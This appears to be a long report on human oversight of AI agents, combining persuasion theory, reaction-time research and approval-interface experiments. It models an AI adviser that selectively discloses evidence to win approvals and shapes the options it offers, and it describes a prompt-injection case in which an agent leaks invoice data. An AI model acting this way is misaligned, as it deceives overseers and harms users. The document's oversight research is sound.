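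Now suppose the adviser wants as many approvals as possible and can choose which test to run on each request. It picks a test that comes back positive for all 30 warranted actions and for 30 of the 70 unwarranted ones. For the network defender, the test might be "unusual outbound traffic at night", which intruders always cause and backups sometimes do. The adviser reports every result truthfully. The approver approves every action that tests positive, since each has a 30 in 60 chance of being warranted, and refuses the rest, which are certainly unwarranted.

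| What the approver gets, per 100 requests | Approved | Unwarranted actions approved | Warranted actions refused | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| All the evidence | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The adviser's chosen test | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The approver knows that only 30% of the requests are warranted and knows how the adviser chose the test, yet he still approves 60%. He is right no more often than if he had refused every request unread. The adviser gets this approval rate by leaving out a second test, such as a comparison with the backup schedule, that would have distinguished the intruders from the backups.

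A stricter approver is harder to persuade. The highest approval rate the adviser can reach is the share of warranted actions divided by the approver's threshold, here 30%/50%, or 60%. With a threshold of 90%, it falls to 33%. But if more than half of the proposed actions are warranted, which is probably common for everyday software agents, an approver with a 50% threshold approves by default, so a biased adviser does best by disclosing nothing.

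The result assumes that the adviser wants approval whether or not the action is warranted, commits to a test in advance and reports the outcome honestly. This commitment would be a strong assumption for a human lobbyist but seems natural for software that fills in the same template for every request. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser without it can't do better, so 60% is a ceiling as long as the approver is rational. An approver who forgets that somebody chose the test could be led to approve much more often.

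The adviser also has to know how often actions are warranted. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. With a threshold of one half, that rate is consistent with anything from 20% to 70% of defendants being guilty. An AI system trained on approval logs might be in a similar position. If developers reward briefs that win approval, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, training could produce a template like this without anyone intending the manipulation.

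### Aligned interests, independent checks and rival briefs

If the adviser wants approval only for warranted actions, its best policy is to disclose everything, but partial alignment may help less than one would hope. Suppose the adviser earns 1 point for each approval and loses *c* points if the approved action was unwarranted. While *c* is below 1, an unwarranted approval still gives it a net gain, so it uses the same misleading test. Above 1, it switches to full disclosure. A company that deducts half a point from its brief-writing system for each bad approval would therefore see no improvement in the briefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar jump in a lobbying example, where the lobbyist discloses everything or nothing depending on how closely his preferred policy follows the public interest.

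An independent check also helps less if the adviser knows about it. Suppose the approver runs a quick check that catches half of the unwarranted actions and never rejects a warranted one. If the adviser doesn't know about the check, approvals fall from 60 to 45, and 30 of those 45 are warranted. If it does know, it can loosen its own test until 60 of the 70 unwarranted actions come back positive. The approver's check removes 30 of them, so he again approves 60 actions, half of them unwarranted. The check would have to catch more than 4/7 of unwarranted actions to improve on the original result. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studies a related case in which an adviser must choose a recommendation before knowing whether the decision maker will also consult a personal AI system.

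A check is weaker still if it uses the same evidence as the brief. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the person and the AI system draw on a common pool of sources, and the person's gain is the value of what the AI system adds to their own knowledge, minus a penalty for using its advice badly. One way to use it badly is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a log entry is three times as likely to appear if an intruder is present. An analyst who thought the chance of an intruder was 30% should raise it to 56% after reading the entry. If the analyst then reads a brief based on the same entry and treats it as a separate finding, they will arrive at 79%.

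Rival briefs are more promising. Under the adviser's best test, the approver is indifferent between approving and refusing every request he approves, so a second adviser who wants refusals needs only slight evidence to change his mind. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that more competition tends to increase the information that advisers reveal. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), advisers compete for the receiver's business, and each discloses more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the receiver deals with just one of several rivals but still gets the full benefit of the information, provided that the rivals are at least slightly unsure of each other's preferences.

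Laboratory evidence supports both halves of the theory. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that a single adviser used a noisy test and the receiver followed its suggestions, while two competing advisers revealed more in total. But two briefs from the same model, trained on the same approvals, aren't really rivals. To get the benefit of competition, a company would have to reward one of the two systems for finding good reasons to refuse, and give approvers time to read both briefs.

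### Four routes of influence

An AI adviser can influence an approver through the requests it shows, the facts it selects, the options it offers and the option it recommends, and each of these needs a different test.

| Route | Example in the network case | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests shown | AI triage ranks the alert as routine, and it waits behind 40 others | Have people review a random sample of low-ranked and discarded requests |
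| Facts selected | The brief includes the night-time traffic but not the backup schedule | Give some approvers the raw logs and compare their answers |
| Options offered | The menu has "disconnect" and "do nothing" but not "block outbound traffic" | Ask some approvers to propose an action before they see the menu |
| Option recommended | The brief marks "disconnect" as recommended | Change the recommendation and keep the evidence the same |

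Ranking and filtering are the hardest for an approver to notice, since he can't object to a request he never sees. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes the standard model of selecting facts, in which an adviser shifts beliefs by choosing what to reveal while the available actions and their payoffs stay the same. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) applies this model to algorithms that choose which features of a case to highlight, and allows for both naive and sophisticated readers.

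An adviser who lists the options limits what the approver can pick. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an intruder, who would do 100 units of damage, and the adviser lists only two options, doing nothing and disconnecting the server. Disconnecting prevents all the damage but causes a loss of 10 units, so it is clearly better than doing nothing, which has an expected loss of 50. Blocking outbound traffic would cause a loss of 2 units and prevent 90% of the damage, for an expected loss of 7. That is better than either listed option, but an approver who reasons correctly from the list will still choose to disconnect. In Aghion and Tirole's model, too, the subordinate chooses which of the projects he has learned about to report.

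The recommendation is the most visible way for an adviser to influence the decision, but removing it may do little good if the same system still chooses the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that an adviser can replace any selection of evidence with a plain recommendation that a rational receiver always follows, and get the same result. The reverse also holds in our example, where "unusual outbound traffic at night" works just as well as "recommended: disconnect".

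### Ministers, civil servants and the case for reliance

A person who follows good advice still seems to be the one deciding. A minister who reads a two-page submission and picks one of its three options hasn't read the consultation responses, but we normally regard the decision as hers. She set the aims, she can send the paper back with questions, and she answers for the result. Reading everything would leave her time for only a few decisions a year, and those might not be better. Aghion and Tirole add that a boss may choose to overrule subordinates only on important matters, and they distinguish this from rubber-stamping.

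But the minister's reliance on her officials works because she has time and sources of information that someone approving an AI action in 30 seconds usually lacks. She has days or weeks to decide, gets rival accounts from other departments, outside experts and journalists, and can question the official who wrote the paper in person. Even so, Max Weber, the sociologist whose account of bureaucracy Aghion and Tirole build on, observed that officials can have substantial control over the administration they serve.

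The two sides partly mean different things by "deciding". A minister who would follow a trusted official's advice whatever the file contained has decided whom to trust, and may have decided well, but she hasn't made an independent decision about the file. Deciding whom to trust is probably good enough for routine, reversible actions, as long as someone keeps testing the adviser. It is a poor basis for an approval meant to catch the adviser's mistakes.

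### What the law looks for

European law has two approaches to whether a person's involvement is real. One, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, concerns design. It requires high-risk AI systems to allow effective oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. For remote biometric identification, generally nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

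In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice instead looked at how people used the output. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and passes the scores to lenders. An applicant refused by a lender wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's calculation was just preparation for it. The court held that the calculation is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU data protection law restricts such decisions if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

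The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same approver. An analyst with training, an override button and 30 seconds might pass a test of what the design allows, yet follow the system so regularly that the system's output would count as the decision under the SCHUFA reasoning. That reasoning wouldn't apply to disconnecting a server, but it could apply to freezing a customer's bank account. One weakness of the reasoning is that someone who checks every case carefully will also have a record of near-total agreement if the adviser is excellent. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and neither rule sets a minimum review time.

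### Measuring whether the person decides

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that a claim about an agent's level of autonomy should fail if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". A low rejection rate alone doesn't establish this. Users of coding agents rarely reject requests, but a 2% rejection rate is right if 2% of requests are bad. A low rate could also mean that the agent has learned not to propose what people refuse. Aghion and Tirole warn that any count of how often bosses overrule subordinates needs correcting for this kind of self-censorship.

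Edit rates are a little more informative, because an approver who changes "disconnect" to "block outbound traffic" has considered an option that wasn't offered. The rate would have to exclude trivial edits. An edit rate that stays the same when the quality of requests changes is a worse sign than a low rate.

Seeded tests come closer to measuring what matters, provided that each known-bad request comes with a confident brief recommending approval and the raw evidence shows the fault. If the brief points out the problem, the test shows only that approvers read briefs. The tests also need a fairly large number of requests. An approver who catches 20 out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 seeded requests without a miss.

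An approver who refuses everything would pass every seeded test, so a company should vary the evidence and the recommendation separately. Suppose, hypothetically, that analysts approve disconnection at these rates:

| | Brief recommends approval | Brief recommends refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Logs show an intruder | 96% | 60% |
| Logs show a routine backup | 70% | 10% |

When the AI system recommends approval, changing the logs changes the approval rate by 26 percentage points, so roughly a quarter of the decisions in that column are independent. When the logs show a routine backup, changing the recommendation changes the rate by 60 points. The analysts do look at the evidence, but the recommendation often outweighs it. Experiments on automation bias also test for this pattern. If the top and bottom figures in the first column were both 96%, the analysts would still have formal authority over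 the server, but no real authority whenever the AI system recommended approval.

The same experiment can compare review times. If the 26-point difference shrinks to 5 when analysts have 30 seconds instead of 2 minutes, the company can see how much is lost by answering faster. The company should mix the test cases into ordinary work throughout the year, because analysts who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

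## Laboratory measurements of how fast a person can make an informed choice

Whether 30 seconds is enough for a review depends partly on how fast people can notice, read and choose. Psychologists have measured all three, though mostly in people pressing buttons, reading passages or sitting in driving simulators, not approving requests. The sum of these measurements is a rough lower limit for the human part of approval latency, and extra staff can't reduce that limit.

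### Pressing the right button

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their average response time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correction for delays in the monitor and mouse. The response was always the same, so the test measures the time needed to notice the target and press the button, but not to make a decision.

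Answering yes or no is a choice between two responses. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, participants saw an arrow and pressed the matching left or right key. Young adults averaged 365 milliseconds and older adults 414. Both averages are probably a little low, because participants had to answer within 500 milliseconds.

Hick's law describes how reaction time grows with the number of choices. If *n* signals are equally likely and each has its own response, the mean reaction time is

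*T* = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*

where *a* is the time for a single signal and *b* is the cost of each doubling. Participants aged 18 to 24 in Woods and colleagues' study averaged 218 milliseconds for one signal. If young adults take 365 for two, *b* is 147 milliseconds, and four signals should take 218 + 2 × 147 = 512 milliseconds. This is only a rough estimate, since it combines two experiments with different equipment.

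Adding "block outbound traffic" to a menu of two options would slow an approver by much more than this estimate, which is less than a tenth of a second. Hick's law applies to practised signals that already determine the right key, but an approver has to read the new option and work out whether it is better than the others.

### Reading the brief

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 40-word brief takes about 10 seconds and a 200-word brief about 50. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the short brief takes most people 8 to 14 seconds and the long one 40 to 69. People read more slowly in a second language, so some approvers in a pool that spans several countries may need more time.

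Brysbaert describes an experiment in which the reading researcher Ronald Carver showed people 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute. They understood less of each passage as the speed rose, but the amount they understood per minute peaked at about 300 words a minute. That speed might be good for getting through the news, but it is worse for an approver who will make the wrong decision if he misses the one sentence about a scheduled backup.

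Approvers may also need to read more slowly than 238 words a minute, because they are looking for something wrong. Some older reading tests asked students to find a word that didn't fit its passage. Students read about 309 words a minute when the texts were at primary-school level. On the Minnesota test, which used college-level texts, they averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At the Minnesota speeds, a 40-word brief takes 16 to 18 seconds and a 200-word brief takes 78 to 92. Students spent part of their time marking the words, but searching for an error in difficult text is probably closer to an approver's task than ordinary reading.

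### Taking control of an automated car

Some automated cars ask the driver to take over when they reach a situation they can't handle. Like an approver, the driver may be busy with something else when the request arrives and has limited time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

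These times end when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, whether or not that is the right response. Understanding the traffic takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people clips of a three-lane road lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. They then placed the surrounding cars on a map and judged each one's speed relative to their own. Their placement stopped improving with clips of about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds may therefore not know where the other cars are, and after 10 seconds may still not know which ones are catching up.

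*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving throughout. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies such findings to people who supervise autonomous vehicles remotely. It also concludes that they perceive a scene quickly but take longer to understand what others in it are doing. Like these operators, the network analyst sees the situation only through a screen, and an intruder's movements are probably harder to follow than a car's.

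Takeover times also depend on how long people think they have. Within the studies Zhang and colleagues compared, giving drivers more time lengthened the average takeover by 1.35 seconds. Claims Journal (2017) reported that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a non-urgent experiment by Eriksson and Stanton. An approver's usual response time is therefore not a good measure of how fast that person could answer in an emergency.

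In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that a minority of drivers take much longer than average. They argue that a deadline based on the mean leaves these drivers too little time. The same argument applies to the timeout on an approval request, especially if the system proceeds when nobody answers.

*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026) cites evidence that alerts with instructions on what to do speed up a driver's takeover, while alerts with more information about the hazard improve the driver's awareness of the situation. If this carries over to decision briefs, a company that tests its briefs only for response time would tend to keep the recommendation and cut the facts.

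### Interruptions and sleep

Being busy slows the first response by about a second. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, while drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were 1.00 second faster. Regaining awareness takes longer, about 7 seconds for visually distracted drivers according to Lu, Happee and de Winter. An analyst halfway through another investigation probably loses more time than that, because he has to recall which machines are involved and later find his place in the work he left. The driving studies don't measure the time it takes to resume interrupted work.

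Sleep inertia, the temporary impairment people experience after waking, affects decisions as well as reaction time. In *The effects of sleep inertia on decision-making performance* (Bruck and Pisani, 1999), a fire alarm woke 12 people twice in one night, after which they played a computer game called Fire Chief for half an hour. In the first few minutes, their performance was as low as 51% of its normal level. After 30 minutes, it could still be 20% below normal. A laboratory report with the same design, *Effects of sleep inertia on decision making performance*, found a shorter impairment, of 12 minutes after waking from deep sleep. The 1999 sample was small, and performing at 51% of normal in a game doesn't mean that an approver would get half their answers wrong.

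Larger reviews also differ on how long sleep inertia lasts. One by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covered 70 studies and found durations from 0 to 35 minutes. *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* gives a typical range of 15 to 30 minutes, but reports that some studies found effects for up to 2 hours. The Sleep Research Society's *Fighting grogginess after sleep* (2023) advises waiting at least 20 minutes after waking before making an important decision.

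This is a serious problem for the network defender, whose decision window is 6 minutes. If the on-call analyst is asleep, he can answer while impaired or wait until it is too late. Kovac, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, suggest replacing on-call duty with fixed shifts, or staggering sleep so that one person is always awake. Both cost money, and someone who stays up all night will also be tired. But when decision windows last only a few minutes, a staffed watch is much better than an on-call rota, even one with a louder alarm. If on-call duty is unavoidable, Kovac and colleagues recommend checklists and a second check by a colleague. They also point out that people judge their own impairment poorly, so asking the analyst whether he feels alert is a weak safeguard.

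Being woken doesn't seem to worsen every kind of error. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports an experiment in which people were phoned about 2.4 hours after they would normally have fallen asleep. They felt much sleepier than the control group but showed no larger anchoring bias, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. An AI system's recommendation comes with reasons and apparent authority, so it could still affect a sleepy approver differently than a number does.

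### Speed against accuracy

Even in the bull's-eye test, Woods and colleagues found that people who responded faster made more false alarms. Psychologists often model a choice as a process of collecting noisy evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough. Someone who demands less evidence will answer sooner but make more mistakes. In a simple version of the model, good and bad requests are equally likely and evidence arrives at a steady rate. The average time needed to bring the error rate down to *e* is then proportional to

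(1 − 2*e*) × ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)

This equals 0.83 for an error rate of 20%, 2.65 for 5% and 4.50 for 1%. If an approver takes 10 seconds to reach 20%, they need 32 seconds in total to reach 5% and 54 to reach 1%. The model assumes that useful evidence keeps arriving, so it doesn't apply if the approver needs to know the backup schedule and the brief doesn't mention it, because reading for another minute won't help.

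Lu and colleagues cite a real example from radiology. Radiologists who had a quarter of a second to look at an X-ray image detected 70% of obvious cancers and 30% of subtle ones, compared with 98% and 74% when they had unlimited time. The time limit lowered detection by 28 percentage points for obvious cancers and 44 for subtle ones. A seeded test that contains only blatantly bad requests could therefore make very fast approvers look safer than they are.

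### When experts recognize the answer

Seventy percent in a quarter of a second is also impressive, and experts in other fields seem to decide quickly in a similar way. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders about difficult decisions and found that they rarely compared options. They recognized the situation as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually works, and imagined carrying it out. If they saw no problem, they went ahead. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. His findings suggest that an experienced analyst may not need 54 seconds to recognize a backup he has seen every night for two years.

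Interviews after the event are weak evidence of how good the decisions were, though, because people may remember their decisions as more orderly than they were. In a joint 2009 paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuitions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Feeling confident isn't a reliable sign that either condition holds.

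Some approvals meet these conditions better than others. An analyst who reviews hundreds of suspicious emails a week, and soon learns which ones were malicious, could develop good intuitions about them. Requests to disconnect a server are rarer, and if the analyst refuses one and nothing visible happens, he may never find out whether there was an intruder. Attackers also imitate normal activity, and an update to the AI system can change what its requests usually mean. Air-defence crews have had to make wartime decisions in seconds, and may get even less practice at making them under real conditions.

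A brief can also remove the cues an expert relies on. If the analyst learned to recognize backups from the shape of a traffic graph, a paragraph describing the traffic may be slower to use than the graph. A company with experienced approvers should probably test briefs that show the original evidence beside the text.

### Three estimates of the floor

The table adds up the time an awake approver needs to decide once the request has reached the screen, excluding waiting and transmission. The first column covers a familiar alarm with two possible answers. The second covers a 40-word brief, read by someone on watch who already knows the network. In the third, the approver also opens two 80-word log extracts and compares them with the brief.

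| Step, in seconds | Familiar alarm | Short brief | Brief with evidence checked | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up and bring a hand to the controls | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Measured in drivers |
| Read the brief | – | 10.1 | 10.1 | Measured reading speed |
| Open the two log extracts | – | – | 10 | Assumed |
| Read the extracts | – | – | 40.3 | Measured reading speed, assumed length |
| Compare them with the brief | – | – | 10 | Assumed |
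| Choose | 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 measured, 5 assumed |
| **Total** | **1.9** | **16.6** | **76.9** | |

The 1.5-second figure is the average time drivers took to put their hands on the wheel in a simulator study that Lu and colleagues cite. The 1.9-second total is plausible, since it is a little below the 2.72-second average for takeovers. The third total is the least certain, because its assumed steps add up to 25 seconds and log entries may not read like ordinary prose. Software that links each claim in the brief to the relevant log line could save most of the 10 seconds spent opening extracts. A 200-word brief would add 40 seconds and bring the total to almost 2 minutes.

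The totals are also averages. Checking the evidence takes 95 seconds instead of 77 for someone who reads 175 words a minute, the slow end of the usual range. It takes 119 seconds at the 130 words a minute that students managed on the Minnesota test.

For the network defender, notification and transmission take another 15 seconds. An analyst on watch could therefore check the evidence and have the server disconnected in about 92 seconds, well within the 6-minute window. If the intruder moves on within 30 seconds, the analyst would have only 15 seconds to respond. The short brief takes 16.6 seconds, so even an analyst who accepted it without opening any logs would, on average, be slightly too late.

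## Experiments on AI briefs and AI filtering: time saved and errors caught

Reading speeds give a rough idea of how long a brief takes to read, but not of how many bad requests approvers catch with it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They had 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each approve or deny 12 actions proposed by an AI agent, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions.

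About two thirds of the bad requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. But a vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by filling a file called report.csv with raw rows from the invoices. Its next request is for permission to send the auditor that file. The user allows the sending tool and has approved the auditor as a recipient, so an approver can spot the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier step where the agent copied the raw rows.

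Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different screen. One gave a short description of the action, and another added the exact details of what the agent would send and where. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step in time order. The last screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, had the same facts as the log but connected them in a statement above the buttons, which explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The approver could open the log entries that supported the statement. The statement didn't say whether sending the attachment would break the user's rule.

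| Screen | Median decision time | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| Exact details | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| Full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| Ledger | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from giving approvers the evidence, which more than doubled the time they took. Organizing it then cut that time by about 5 seconds, or 14%. Even with the full log, the median time was only half of the 77 seconds estimated above for reading a brief and checking two log extracts, so some volunteers may have skimmed.

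Volunteers approved 39 of 120 bad requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. This difference is uncertain because it is only 10 requests and because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Two inattentive people who approved everything would add about nine bad approvals to a group of 20. After adjusting for differences between volunteers, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They didn't preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

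### When few requests are bad

The half-malicious test set is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply these rates at work. People will be suspicious when half the requests they see are bad. If only one request in a hundred were bad, an approver who refused 14% of good requests, as the ledger group did, would refuse about 18 good ones for every bad one they stopped. Colleagues would complain, and the approver would probably become more lenient.

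Signal detection theory, a standard model from psychology, gives an idea of how much this matters. In this model, each request gives the approver a noisy impression of danger, and they refuse it if the impression is strong enough. If approvers with the ledger kept the same ability to tell good requests from bad but became lenient enough to refuse only 2% of good ones, they would approve about 61% of bad requests instead of 24%. The figure would be 67% with the full log and 79% with the short description. The ledger would still do best, but it would not be a reliable safeguard. Trials with working security analysts are closer to real conditions in this respect.

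Whether the extra seconds are worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad approval does. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests reporting the level of harm at which the answer changes. Compared with the short description, the ledger takes about 17 seconds more per request and stops about 31 more of every 100 bad requests. If half of all requests are bad, the ledger is worthwhile when a bad approval does more harm than losing about 2 minutes of someone's time. If only one in a hundred is bad, the threshold is about 90 minutes. These figures leave out the harm from refusing more good requests. Still, sending confidential invoices to an outsider probably does much more harm than losing 90 minutes, while misnaming a folder doesn't.

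### Recommendations with quoted evidence

The ledger leaves the judgement to the approver. Other briefs recommend an answer, and researchers have tested some of these in courts. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the paperwork meets the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, research attorneys have about four minutes per debt-collection case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 92 such requests that the court had granted and found six with defects that should have stopped the judgment.

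They then built an assistant that marks each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied". It first picks out relevant quotes and tables from the case file. The software looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. After this check, the assistant writes its recommendation, with links to the highlighted passages. The check prevents invented quotations, but the assistant can still overlook or misread a passage.

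Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant, and had up to 10 minutes per case. The assistant cut the average time per requirement from about 49 seconds to 37, a saving of 25.9%. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. Time savings ranged from 24% to 34% for five of the seven requirements, but were 7% and 18% for the other two and could have been due to chance for those two. The assistant saved the most time when students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact such as the date of the last payment.

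The accuracy gain came mostly from students rejecting fewer valid filings. Worledge and colleagues' figures for each requirement imply that wrong rejections fell from roughly 145 to 75. Defects caught rose from about 67 to 75 out of 89, and six of the eight extra catches involved one requirement, that the plaintiff not ask for more than the original complaint did. An approver who misses a defect makes a bad approval, so the evidence that such briefs prevent bad approvals is much weaker than the overall accuracy figure suggests.

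How much the students added is also unclear. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used the assistant beat it by 1 to 3 points on six requirements and did slightly worse on the seventh, though chance could explain differences that small. They corrected most of its mistakes, but also followed some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students got right. The experiment was a single four-hour session. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff check less once they trust the assistant.

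### Faster searches and false confidence

A brief can help people find errors faster and still leave them too sure of the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports tentative evidence of this from a study of an agent that searches the web to answer questions. Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. For four answers, they had the agent's usual record of steps and screenshots. For the other four, they also had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the relevant parts of the record. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, and a red cross meant it had found contrary information.

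With the list, participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly, compared with 35 of 48 without it. They took an average of 230 seconds to spot a wrong answer, compared with 271 without the list. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. With only 12 participants, the interval for the time saved includes no effect, and the interval for the difference in confidence barely excludes it.

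The check marks may explain part of this. The researchers made them by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green check mark. In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, volunteers' stated confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the ledger than with the log. The ledger describes what will happen, so approvers have to compare it with the rule themselves instead of seeing that comparison marked as done. The two studies used different tasks and people, though, so this explanation needs a direct test.

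An earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, also with 12 employees, fits the same pattern. It compared a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with linked evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. However, the list was the slowest to use, at almost nine minutes per answer instead of six and a half. Each format also came with different questions, some of which may have been easier.

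Sensible steps can still lead to a wrong answer. In another of their studies, an agent had to compare the price of an annual aquarium pass with that of daily tickets. It often couldn't find the youth price and estimated one instead. This happened to six people, and only three noticed. A brief that read "looked up ticket prices, then compared the totals" would have described the process fairly but left out the crucial fact that the youth price was an estimate.

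### Battle plans in seconds

AI systems can also save time by drawing up options. The US Air Force tested this in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, seven teams built software to recommend which weapon system should attack a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under 10 seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone and was about as accurate as they were.

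Major General Robert Claude, one of the officers involved, was more cautious. He told reporters that human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced 10 in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that this was about 400 times faster per plan, but also reported that some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes Claude as saying that they "weren't necessarily completely viable". This doesn't necessarily contradict the official account, because the human plans may have been no better.

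The third experiment involved more complex plans and operators from the US, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Deb Henley, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's options were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this result with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning software made subtle errors.

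The official articles don't report how many plans the experimenters scored, what counted as viable or who judged it. They also compare the best machine with typical human performance, which makes the machine look better than it is. If seven systems all produce viable plans 80% of the time and each is scored on 30 plans, the best of the seven will score about 90% on average by luck alone. The Air Force collected data on operators' performance and workload, but the articles give only general conclusions from it.

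The published times also exclude the commander's decision. In the second experiment, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 10 seconds each, a commander would need 50 minutes to look at all the options for one problem. In practice the software would have to shortlist them, which gives it the kind of influence over the options that Kamenica and Gentzkow's approver never sees. Planners who spend 19 minutes on a plan probably also learn a lot about fuel, routes and risks. A person who picks a finished plan after one minute misses that, so some of the 18 minutes saved would have gone into understanding the situation.

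### Organizing the evidence or replacing it

The useful briefs in these experiments save time mostly by helping the approver find the evidence, which the approver still looks at. The ledger connects a file to its source, and the court assistant opens the page with the payment date. A brief can also save time because the approver reads it instead of the evidence. This may look better if only time is measured, and the difference appears only when the brief is wrong.

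In an experiment described by Worledge and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students AI highlights or AI summaries of legal complaints. Highlighting the original text cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. One possible reason is that careful readers went back to the complaint anyway, so the summary only added to their reading.

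Lijo's model of checking makes the difference precise. Suppose a brief is wrong with probability *q*. If it is wrong, the time needed to find the error follows an exponential distribution with mean *κ*. A bad approval costs *c*, and refusing a bad request costs nothing. An approver who wants to minimize the total cost should check for

*κ* × ln(*qc*/*κ*)

as long as *q* is greater than *κ*/*c*. If *q* is smaller than that, checking isn't worth the time. An approver who follows this rule lets errors through on a share *κ*/*c* of all requests, and *q* doesn't appear in that expression.

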